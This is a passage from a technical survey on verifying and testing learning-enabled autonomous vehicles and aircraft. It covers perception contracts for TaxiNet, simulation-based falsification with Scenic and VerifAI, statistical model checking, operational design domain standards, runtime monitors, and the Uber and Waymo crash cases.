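Contracts fitted to data describe one particular network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives a requirement for TaxiNet without using data or the network itself. It assumes the worst case, in which the network may return any estimate at any time, and computes which sequences of estimates are harmless.

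Their smallest model has three bands for the offset from the centre line, with limits at 2.7 metres on either side, and three for the heading, with limits at about 11.7 degrees. That gives nine possible estimates. The method has four steps:

1. Combine the controller with the aircraft's motion, and mark every state beyond the safety limits as a failure.
2. Mark every state from which the aircraft can fail before the next estimate arrives.
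3. Group together all runs with the same visible history. If any run in a group fails, count that history as harmful.
4. Delete the harmful histories.

The result is an automaton, a diagram of states and permitted transitions, that accepts exactly the harmless sequences. Păsăreanu and colleagues call it the weakest assumption because the system is safe if and only if the network satisfies it.

If the visible history includes the true states as well as the estimates, the automaton also yields requirements for single images. Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand band and points to the right. Only a left turn keeps it within the limits, and the controller turns left for three of the nine estimates: "right of the line, pointing right", "right of the line, pointing straight" and "on the line, pointing right". The last two are wrong but harmless, because they lead to the same turn. A developer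 can therefore test or train the network to return any of the three, rather than only the correct one. The team's industrial partner uses these requirements to help specify the network. If errors in offset and heading are independent, the error rates published with the model imply that TaxiNet returns one of the three acceptable estimates about 74 per cent of the time.

The true state is unknown on a real taxiway, so the team built, for use during operation, a second automaton that refers only to estimates. It monitors the network's output and stops the aircraft when a sequence of estimates becomes harmful. A model checker confirmed that the monitored system never exceeds its limits.

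A monitor can guarantee safety even when all its information comes from a network that may be arbitrarily wrong, because the modelled aircraft always starts on the centre line and responds to each steering command in exactly one way. The estimates determine the commands, which in turn determine the true position. The monitor's seven states correspond one to one to the seven combinations of offset and heading that the aircraft can reach. The monitor therefore tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning, and a controller with the same information could steer without a camera. On a real taxiway, wind and uneven brakes would make the position uncertain. The estimate-only assumption would then become stricter and might exclude every sequence.

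The monitor is also restrictive. When an aircraft starts on the centre line, the monitor has about an 8 per cent chance of stopping it within two steering decisions, according to a hand calculation from the published error rates. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of a stop approaches 1 on long runs, though more slowly when the network is more accurate. With 101 offset bands, the automaton has 301 states, and computing the assumption took 82 seconds on a laptop.

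### Quotients and controllers that tolerate errors

Some tools derive a missing requirement by a kind of division. They divide the system's contract by the controller's, and the quotient is the contract that perception has to satisfy. PACTI, a tool for calculating with contracts, can compute such quotients. Mitra and colleagues explain that its user can also specify a minimum probability of meeting the system-level contract. PACTI then returns a perception contract as a confusion matrix, which the engineer can compare with measured error rates. This removes the need for a real network to conform perfectly, but the questions about independence that affect confusion matrices arise again.

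An engineer can also keep the network and change the controller. Ghosh and colleagues, whose work Mitra and colleagues summarise, model the perception errors as a set of possible outputs for each state, using simulated failures of the whole system as a guide. They then generate a controller that keeps the system safe for every output in the set. The guarantee again depends on the set containing every error that occurs in use.

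### Assumptions that the system can check for itself

Seshia and colleagues propose that engineers extract the assumptions behind a system's safety proof during design, and that the system monitor them. They call this introspective environment modelling. Ideally, engineers would extract the weakest sufficient assumptions, but these may be too complicated to monitor or to explain to a human operator. The engineers may then have to accept stronger assumptions, which fail more often. Seshia and colleagues report that the extraction works in simple cases but needs more research to become practical.

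A system cannot monitor a perception contract, because checking M(s, ŝ) requires the true state s. An inverse contract instead maps each estimate ŝ to a set of states that should contain the true one.

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tested this on a real quadcopter that had to land on a small pad. The quadcopter knew its own position from a motion-capture system and located the pad with a camera and ordinary marker-detection software. The two measurements were not synchronised, which caused most of the error. From 5,000 measurements, the team trained a small network to output an ellipsoid around the pad's likely position. The training penalised ellipsoids that missed the true position. It also penalised large ellipsoids, because one that fills the room always contains the pad but doesn't help locate it.

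If the ellipsoid fits into a box of 10 by 10 by 5 centimetres, the quadcopter lands. Otherwise it flies to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measures again. The quadcopter landed safely in all 10 trials, while a version that treated every estimate as nearly exact failed in 9. Nothing guarantees that the next measurement will be better, so the quadcopter could in principle keep measuring forever.

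The ellipsoid did not contain the pad's true position in 0.19 per cent of test measurements. When Sun and colleagues increased the camera's image buffer from one to five, which made the images lag further behind, the rate rose to 11.05 per cent. This change to a software setting invalidated the contract even though the quadcopter, the pad and the room stayed the same. The method gave the quadcopter no way to detect the problem.

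*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses inverse contracts to correct a car's estimates. A network returns a set of possible states for each estimate, and the controller acts as if the most dangerous of them were true. If the estimated gap to the car ahead is 20 metres and the set runs from 14 to 23, the controller receives 14. The correction preserves safety if the set always contains the true state and if any action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. The second condition is plausible for braking but doubtful for steering, because a steering correction that suits a car on the right of its lane is wrong for a car on the left.

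The experiments covered cruise control with lane keeping in CARLA, on three roads, in six kinds of weather and with three controllers. With exact information, the car was safe in all 54 combinations. With estimates from two standard vision networks, it was safe only in the 9 with clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and on average the car took only 2.8 per cent longer to finish.

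Miao and colleagues attribute the remaining 12 failures to sets that did not contain the true state. In separate test data, the sets contained it 91.2 per cent of the time. The outcome also depended heavily on the controller. In the same bad weather and with the same vision networks, the correction succeeded in all 15 cases with the simplest steering method, in 12 with another and in only 6 with the third. Either some controllers brought the car into positions where the sets were less reliable, or some were less affected by a wrong set. A conformance rate measured separately from the controller does not show which explanation is correct.

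## Searching simulated environments for system failures

Error tables and perception contracts replace the network with a simpler description. A simulator can instead run the actual network and controller in a detailed scene, however large the network is, but each simulation covers only one scene. An engineer therefore has to choose which scenes to simulate, and can use the system-level property to guide that choice.

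### Scoring a run by how close it came to failure

A search program learns little from a thousand runs if it records only "safe" for each. Falsification tools therefore compute a score ρ, which is positive if the run satisfies the property and negative if it violates it. For the property "the distance always exceeds 2.5 metres", the score is

ρ = (smallest distance during the run) − 2.5

A run with a score of 0.3 is a better place to continue the search than one with a score of 30. Signal temporal logic has a rule for scoring each combination of conditions. The score of "A and B" is the smaller of the two scores, and the score of "A at some time" is the largest score that A reaches. Suppose an aircraft must come within 1.5 metres of the centre line in the first ten seconds and then stay there. The score is 0.5 if it quickly settles 1 metre from the line and −2.5 if it settles 4 metres away.

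The search varies properties of the scene, such as the time of day, instead of pixels. Some sampling methods, such as uniform random sampling and the Halton sequence, do not use the scores of earlier runs. The Halton sequence fills a range evenly. Between 6 am and 6 pm, for example, it can begin with noon, 9 am, 3 pm, 7.30 am and 1.30 pm. Active methods use the scores of earlier runs to choose the next scene. Cross-entropy sampling, an active method, gradually shifts the probabilities towards the ranges that produced low scores.

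### Comparing perfect and always-wrong perception

To avoid searching for harmless errors, Dreossi and colleagues first find out where an error could matter. In their emergency-braking model, a radar measures distances up to 30 metres, and an image classifier warns of vehicles further away. The obstacle is a stationary car. The search has five steps:

1. Simulate the system with a perfect classifier, for initial speeds up to 40 miles per hour and initial distances up to 60 metres. Record the combinations from which the car avoids a collision.
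2. Repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. These form the region of uncertainty.
4. Search for images that the real classifier gets wrong, but only at distances in this region.
5. Simulate the complete system with those images.

The first two steps need no images, so they search over only two numbers. For the fourth step, the team pasted a car into a picture of a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. This replaces the enormous space of possible images with three numbers, each between 0 and 1. The team tested 1,000 combinations on AlexNet, an image classifier, and interpolated between the results to map its likely errors. The map's predictions differed from AlexNet's output on about 9 per cent of 300 further images, so the team could use it only to find candidates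 for the last step.

AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, between the two lanes. In the complete system, these misses caused collisions at speeds from 25 miles per hour when the obstacle was 40 metres away, 27 at 45 metres and 31 at 56 metres. At 27 miles per hour, moving the obstacle to the right side of the picture kept the car 9 metres away from it, which confirms that the miss caused the collision.

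Other candidates were harmless. Starting at 28 miles per hour from 50 metres away, the car kept a distance of almost 10 metres. A second classifier, Inception-v3, failed on an isolated image of a car less than 5 metres away, but at that distance the system relies on the radar.

Discarding every state that is safe when the classifier is always wrong assumes that a mixture of right and wrong answers is never worse than all wrong answers. This is plausible for a simple brake, but it could be false for a planner that changes its plan whenever an object disappears and reappears.

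In a second experiment, the team skipped the two extreme cases and searched directly for errors in a network that detects cows on the road. The network was 95 per cent accurate on its validation images. The team varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the image. Most of the misclassified images they then simulated led to a collision with the cow.

### Scenic and VerifAI

Three numbers can describe a pasted car, but not a busy junction. Scenic is a programming language for describing a distribution over scenes. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, used it to recreate a 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a car turning left hit a self-driving car. In words, the main part of their program reads:

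- Put the self-driving car anywhere along the middle of its lane.
- Put a second car anywhere along the middle of the left-turn lane.
- Put a stopped car where it blocks the view, up to half a metre to either side of the middle of its lane.
- Put another car 5 to 8 metres behind that one.

Each time a Scenic program runs, it generates a different scene that fits the description. The program can also include conditions that every scene must meet, and Scenic discards any that do not.

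The tool VerifAI carries out the search. It takes a Scenic program, a simulator and a property, then repeatedly samples a scene, simulates it and computes the score. It stores each scene and its score in a table, which an engineer can search for patterns among the failures. In one test, a car had to change lanes to avoid traffic cones around a broken-down vehicle. VerifAI varied the positions, the colour of the vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. In these simulations, the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

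### TaxiNet in the flight simulator

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes a full cycle of search, diagnosis and retraining. Boeing supplied TaxiNet without revealing its training images, so the Berkeley researchers could not know in advance where its gaps were. The Scenic program varied the time of day, the type of cloud, the amount of rain, and the aircraft's starting position (up to 8 metres from the centre line) and heading (up to 30 degrees off course). In each run, TaxiNet steered the aircraft for 30 seconds in the flight simulator X-Plane. To pass, the aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centre line in the first ten seconds and stay there.

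The aircraft passed 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway altogether in 9.1 per cent. Failures were therefore easy to find, and identifying their causes was more useful.

Plots of the scores against each condition suggested three causes of failure. TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also steered off the runway where another runway crossed it, about 1,450 metres from the start, because the crossing obscured the painted lines. Between 2 and 3 pm, TaxiNet did badly under a clear sky, although the images were bright and it did very well at noon. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

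Finally, the team replaced the network's estimates with the true values and repeated the failed runs. The aircraft then passed every time, so the controller had not caused the failures.

They then trained new versions with the same number of images as the original:

| Version | Passed | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Trained on random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
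| Trained on evenly spread scenes from the program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Trained on extra scenes from the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. The last version rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still usually strayed several metres from the line there. It also did worse than the other retrained versions elsewhere on the runway. The researchers consider a failure rate of 14 per cent clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype.

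Adding failures to the training data did not reliably help. Starting from the version with an 82 per cent pass rate, the team trained further with 20 per cent more images. The pass rate rose to 85 per cent when the added images showed ordinary random scenes, stayed at 82 when the scenes came from a distribution concentrated on failures, and fell to 73 when the images showed only the crossing. The retrained versions also had an advantage over the original, because their training images and the test scenes came from the same program or a close variant of it. The table therefore gives little evidence of how they would perform in conditions outside the program, such as snow or another airport.

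### From the simulator to a test track

A failure found in simulation may be caused by the simulator rather than the system being tested. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked this with a real Lincoln car running Apollo, an open-source driving system. They built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California and simulated the car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops for a moment and walks on. The Scenic program varied when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they pause. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart, which leaves little room because the car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre.

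Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2 per cent violated the property. The team chose two of these, three cases that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were safe by a wide margin. They repeated the seven cases on the track with a dummy pulled along on a moving platform:

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Share with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision | 62.5% |
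| Safe | 15 | 1 | 93.3% |

If the simulator had no predictive value, the chance of at least five of the six unsafe runs falling among those eight would be less than 1 per cent. This calculation treats the runs as independent, which is a favourable assumption because they repeat only seven cases. The percentages are also very uncertain. Even with independent runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 62.5 per cent figure is about 24 to 91 per cent. More runs would have taken a lot of work, since eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs.

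Recordings from the car suggested why it failed. In the collision, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining four, it alternated between giving way and trying to pass first. Only the collision was a perception failure, so a test of the perception network alone would probably have missed the other five unsafe runs.

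The simulator predicted outcomes much more accurately than distances. In one case, the smallest distance between the car and the dummy was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres on the track, a near miss. In another, it ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand, so Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again using their actual timing. On average, the simulated and real paths still differed by 5 to 11 units at the worst point, on a measure that combines metres and seconds. If this difference had a small enough limit, an engineer could transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the road, but a difference of several metres is too large when the required distance is 2.5 metres.

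### Learned world models as simulators

Building a digital copy of a place takes a lot of work, and detailed simulations are slow, so researchers have begun to use learned world models. These are networks that predict what happens next from the current situation and the action taken. *DreamTest* (2026) trains one on records of an agent's training. The world model estimates which test configurations will end in failure, and the real simulator then checks the ones that seem most likely to fail.

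When a world model is used to search for failures, a false alarm leads to one extra check, but nobody checks a failure that the model does not predict. Current world models often miss failures in this way. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested models for robot arms on 484 actions that had failed in a conventional simulator. After fine-tuning on the standard data, the models predicted success for 80 per cent of these actions. Training on other confirmed failures reduced the share to between 30 and 43 per cent.

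A world model can be accurate on average but still wrong about failures. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) compared a world model with a reference simulator on 1,691 movements of a simulated humanoid robot. The median difference in outcome was only 0.004. But the robot fell in 28 of the movements, and in 23 of those the world model predicted that it would stay on its feet, so a search in this model would have missed most of the falls.

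World models have done better at ranking versions of a robot's control software. *WALL-SS* (2026) reports 600 matched runs, each carried out once in a world model and once on a physical robot. The world model ranked two versions correctly in 89 per cent of 59 comparisons and identified the best version for four of six tasks. Its predictions were most often too optimistic for steps that involve contact, especially inserting one object into another. An engineer could use it to choose between two versions, but not to conclude that the better one is safe.

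Results from conventional simulators can differ just as badly. In *ROBOGATE* (2026), the same robot-control network was nearly perfect in one simulator and failed completely in another. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) addresses this by combining many easy-to-run simulations with a few tests on the target system. Each new test result improves the prediction of where the target system will fail next. On driving, manipulation and walking-robot tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and standard active methods.

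### Statistical model checking

If an engineer draws scenes independently from a fixed distribution, the share of failures also estimates the failure probability. Statistical model checking turns this estimate into a guarantee with a stated confidence. The original TaxiNet passed 55.2 per cent of 4,000 independent runs, so its true pass rate is between about 53.7 and 56.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

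A set of runs with no failures also gives an upper bound on the failure probability. If each run fails with probability p, the probability that n runs are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds roughly 3/n. After 4,000 safe runs, the failure probability is therefore at most about 1 in 1,300, with 95 per cent confidence. To show that it is below one in a million, an engineer would need about 3 million safe runs, or nearly three years of simulated taxiing at 30 seconds per run.

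Mitra and colleagues describe a method that uses the structure of a Scenic program to split scenarios that take hours or days into short ones. Computers can simulate the parts in parallel, and the combined results give the same guarantee as complete runs. The method works for properties whose future satisfaction depends only on the current state.

The guarantee applies to the simulator and to the distribution that produced the scenes. An active search changes that distribution, so the share of its runs that fail is not an estimate of the failure probability under the original distribution. In the TaxiNet study, cross-entropy sampling ended up placing 79 per cent of the starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, where the original program placed 10 per cent. To estimate the original probability, an engineer would have to give each run from that stretch about an eighth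 of its normal weight and correct for the other conditions in the same way.

Even a fixed distribution can be the wrong one. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs and is sold with a promise of 90 per cent accuracy. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. With Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent, so the second tester would wrongly reject the product.

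Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to a structured description of the ODD. The engineer states how often each condition, such as a season or a type of weather, occurs and how the conditions depend on one another. A program computes a joint distribution and draws representative test scenes from it. The engineer can also reweight old test results when the expected conditions change. The proposal's main example is a system that detects obstacles on railway tracks. The result depends on the engineer's estimates, which are hardest to make for rare conditions.

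Wiesbrock also argues that a single wrong answer does not show that an AI system is defective, because every such system makes some mistakes. That is reasonable for classifying a picture of a cat, but a single failure of a whole vehicle can reveal a cause that will recur, such as the shadow that made TaxiNet fail on clear afternoons.

Random sampling can easily miss such a cause if it requires several conditions at once. Suppose TaxiNet failed only under a clear sky, during one ten-minute period of the day and on one 100-metre stretch of runway. The Scenic program would produce this combination about once in 13,000 scenes, so 4,000 random runs would have about a 73 per cent chance of missing it. If an aircraft crossed that stretch during those ten minutes every day, TaxiNet would fail on every clear day.

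## Operating conditions and failures of deployed systems

Once a car or aircraft is in service, someone has to check whether it is still operating under the conditions assumed in its proofs and tests. Manufacturers usually describe these conditions in an operational design domain (ODD).

### What an ODD contains

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually known by its number, ISO 34503, gives makers of automated driving systems a common list of attributes for describing an ODD. The list has three branches:

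- Scenery covers everything that stays in place, such as the type of road, its lanes, surface and junctions. Traffic lights and movable bridges also belong here.
- Environmental conditions cover weather, particles in the air, light and data connections.
- Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle itself.

An ODD can allow a condition, exclude it, or allow it only when another condition holds. A manufacturer might permit rain of up to 5 millimetres per hour, exclude snow, and permit night driving only on roads with street lighting. In the notation of the closed loop, these entries define W, the set of permitted conditions. They do not specify the probability of each condition or the function g, which determines what the camera records in such rain. Two engineers could therefore start from the same ODD, build different environment models and reach different conclusions about the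 same car.

ISO also defines a target operational domain, the real conditions in the place where the system will be used. It accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything that can occur there. The system therefore needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its ODD, and its developers should also test it in scenarios outside the ODD. The standard is inconsistent about whether the target domain usually contains the ODD or the reverse. It leaves out requirements for monitoring conditions during a drive.

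### Standards for safety within the stated conditions

A system can be unsafe inside its ODD even when nothing has broken. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards. Engineers following the standard look for weaknesses in a function's specification and performance, and for the triggering conditions that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. The shadow that made TaxiNet fail on clear afternoons would be a triggering condition. Engineers also have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified yet.

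ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024 and applies these ideas to AI components in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive the component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, manage the training and test data as part of the safety work, and keep checking the component after release. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less formal agreement than a full ISO standard.

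The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second edition of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. In this non-binding guidance, EASA asks applicants to define an operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component, show that the training data represent that domain, and monitor the component in operation.

The industry standard that should accompany it, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft. Its joint committee, from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, has existed since 2019. In mid-2025 EUROCAE aimed to publish the standard by the end of the year. It opened the draft for comment in August, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). A presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists 31 December 2026, with supporting documents on use cases due in mid-2027.

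### Conditions for the aircraft and conditions for the network

Engineers can state operating conditions for the whole system, such as rain or runway type, or for the network, such as image brightness and contrast. ISO 34503 uses "operational design domain" (ODD) for the whole driving system. EASA uses "ODD" for the learned component and "operational domain" for the system. The distinction matters because the network may fail in some conditions that suit the aircraft and work in others that do not.

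Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a detector of European traffic signs to illustrate possible mismatches between the operational design domain (ODD), the training data and what the network has learned. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that is common in the data.

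*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measured such mismatches for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside an approach cone. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway and up to 4 degrees to either side, and also limits the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. Of 12,212 images in a public training set made for this task, only 64 per cent were inside the cone. The team discarded the rest before training.

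They then tested three monitors, each of which can reject an image:

- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the cone, using other sensors.
- The image monitor measures brightness, saturation, edges and the amount of detail, and rejects values that were extreme in the training data.
- The network monitor compares values from the network's last layer with those recorded when its detections were correct.

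The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of them, by a strict criterion for how well its box must overlap the runway. The following percentages come from a hand calculation with the published results:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
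| Image | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Network | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught about half of the errors, a result Dario and colleagues emphasise, but they also rejected two-fifths of the images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors. The ODD monitor did barely better than chance, so the limits of the approach cone are almost no help in predicting where this network fails. Limits on weather might be more useful, but the team could not test them because the images came with no weather data.

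A second test added fog, blur, noise or excess brightness to the images. The ODD monitor cannot detect these changes because the aircraft's position stays the same. In the heaviest fog, the network was still right on 71 per cent of the images, but the image monitor rejected 95 per cent. With a medium blur resembling frosted glass, the network was wrong on 39 per cent, and the image monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors. Limits on image statistics can be too strict for one disturbance and too loose for another. The team considers the current rate of false alarms too high for safety-critical use.

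The pinhole equations can connect the two levels for the aircraft's position, but connecting them for rain needs a learned sensor model or a collection of recorded images.

### Operating conditions derived from data

Experts usually write an ODD early in development, when they may not know how the conditions depend on one another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead compute it from recorded states, each a list of numbers such as altitude and speed. Every recorded state x_i gives nearby states an affinity between 0 and 1:

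α_i(x) = exp( −½ Σ_k (x_k − x_i,k)² / v_i,k )

The index k runs over the variables, and v_i,k determines how far the influence of x_i extends. It is larger where recorded states lie close together. The combined affinity is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded states each give x an affinity of 0.6 and the others give it none, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A state belongs to the ODD if its total reaches a threshold. The team sets the threshold by conformal prediction, so that a new state from the same source has at most a 10 per cent chance of falling below it. Engineers can also mark records as outside the ODD, and the method then reduces the influence of nearby states until it excludes those records.

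The test used two systems related to ACAS Xu, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, whose true operating ranges are known. The method's input was 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99 per cent of the test states that the method accepted were inside the true ranges. But it accepted only 59 per cent of the test states inside the vertical system's range and 46 per cent of those inside the horizontal system's, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either range.

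The new method was much better at excluding gaps in the data than a simpler method, the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data. When the team left a region out of the vertical system's data, the convex hull wrongly included 55 per cent of the test states from that region. The new method included 4 per cent, and 0.6 per cent after the team marked records from the region as outside.

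Christensen and colleagues point out that the resulting ODD covers conditions where data are dense, which are not necessarily conditions where the system is safe. A state that regularly leads to a collision would be inside the ODD if it appeared often enough in the recordings. The search for safe landing conditions through perception contracts instead removes conditions because the estimates there are bad. The data-based method also needs numerical variables, so for a camera someone would first have to choose the quantities that describe a scene.

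### Monitors that learn from observable variables

The true state is unavailable during a drive, so a monitor has to predict violations from variables the car can observe, such as its speed, its steering and the network's estimates.

Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis, applies a framework from 2022 that defines the ODD in these terms. Let σ be a sequence of observations and d a number of steps. Then

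σ is in the ODD if every run that produces σ satisfies the safety property for the next d steps

Several true situations can produce the same σ, and a single dangerous one is enough to exclude it. Nobody can compute this set for a realistic system, so engineers train a classifier to approximate it:

1. Simulate many runs, here with Scenic programs, and record only what the real system could observe.
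2. Label each sequence of observations according to whether a violation occurred d steps later.
3. Train a classifier on the labelled sequences. Cluitmans uses a decision tree because people can read it.
4. Run the system with the monitor in new simulations. Add the missed violations and false alarms to the training data, and train again.

In Cluitmans's tests, a car had to avoid a parked car and braked whenever the monitor raised an alarm. In the simple scenario, very few runs ended in a collision and the alarm rate was stable. In more complex scenarios, the alarm rate became very high compared with the collision rate. Cluitmans attributes this to decision trees that overfit the training data. On real streets, the definition may be another cause. If the car cannot observe whether a child is standing behind a van, even a perfect monitor must raise an alarm at every parked van that could hide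 a child who steps out too late for the car to stop.

An alarm can also be correct but too late. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres and 2.5 seconds to stop, a monitor that predicts only one second ahead cannot prevent the collision.

Instead of stopping the car, a monitor can switch to a more suitable controller. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, train one to choose among several networks according to the weather, the time of day and similar conditions, with a verified fail-safe controller as the last resort. For controller c and conditions ξ, they model the probability of a violation as

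P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ_c · ξ))

where θ_c is a list of weights learned from simulated runs. In two simulated driving scenarios, this was considerably safer and performed better than methods that ignore the conditions. The team also proves a bound on how much worse the learned choice can be than the best choice of this form.

With this formula, the modelled probability can only rise or only fall as one variable increases and the others stay the same. In the landing study with perception contracts, glare was a problem only at intermediate sun angles. A monitor given the sun's angle as a single number could not learn this pattern, although an engineer who knew of the problem could add a suitable variable.

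Some conditions in an ODD, such as worn road markings, have no ordinary sensor. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether general vision-language models could recognise 232 such elements, some from ISO 34503. The models did best when the prompts contained definitions and split the task among several specialised roles. The test used only ten images per element, mostly from daytime, and measured how often a model found the element but not how often it gave false positives. A monitor of this kind is also a perception network, so glare that causes the main perception system to fail can cause the monitor to fail too.

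### The assumptions that researchers state

A monitor can check an assumption directly only if someone has written it down. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined how often researchers do so. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from 104 papers, dated 2014 to 2024, on the control, verification and run-time protection of systems that combine software with physical machinery. They developed labels while reading, revised them until new papers fitted without further changes, and had a second person label 10 to 20 per cent of the material as a check.

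The labels fell into four groups:

| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The model, such as its form and accuracy | 53.8% |
| External constraints, such as other agents and faults | 19.0% |
| Physical limits, starting states and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27 per cent, but assumptions about perception supported safety guarantees less often than feasibility or performance guarantees. Few papers stated any property of the neural networks they used. Many safety guarantees held only for particular starting states, which makes them hard to compare.

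The 8.5 per cent figure may understate how much attention researchers pay to perception, because some papers include perception in a general model of the system, which the survey counts under a different label. Many papers on control also assume perfect sensing by giving the controller the exact state, and the survey doesn't count this under sensing if the paper never mentions it. The survey can show that such assumptions are rarely explicit, but not how often they are false in practice.

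### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records and published its report in 2019.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the class changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it never predicted her path correctly. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because of false alarms.

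The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the inattention of the safety operator, who was looking at a phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour and was about 110 metres from Herzberg when it first detected her. By a hand calculation, braking at 2 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 97 metres. The sensors therefore detected her early enough for the car to stop, but the software failed to use the detections.

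The NTSB did not test whether a better environment model would have exposed the fault, so any answer is an inference. A scenario program that let pedestrians cross anywhere would have contradicted the design's assumption. But an ODD that only listed "pedestrians" would not have helped, because ISO 34503 leaves road users' behaviour to the test scenarios. A simulated pedestrian without a bicycle might also have been too easy to classify. To reproduce this failure, the search would have needed to include people pushing bicycles and run the car's actual perception software. Uber also assumed that the operator would be attentive, which a model of roads and weather would not include.

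### A utility pole and poor visibility

In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a utility pole at low speed while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo recalled the software of 672 cars the following month. It wrote in its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that such a collision could happen only when a pole stood within the road's boundaries with no hard edge mapped in front of it, the perception system estimated that hitting it would do little damage, and the pole was in the car's intended path.

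This is the manufacturer's explanation, not the finding of an independent investigation. If it is right, a list of permitted roads and weather would not have revealed the fault, since an alley in dry weather is an ordinary place for such a car. A simulation that varied pole positions and removed edges from the map probably would have revealed it, but one that took the poles and edges from Waymo's own map might have missed it, because the map was part of the problem.

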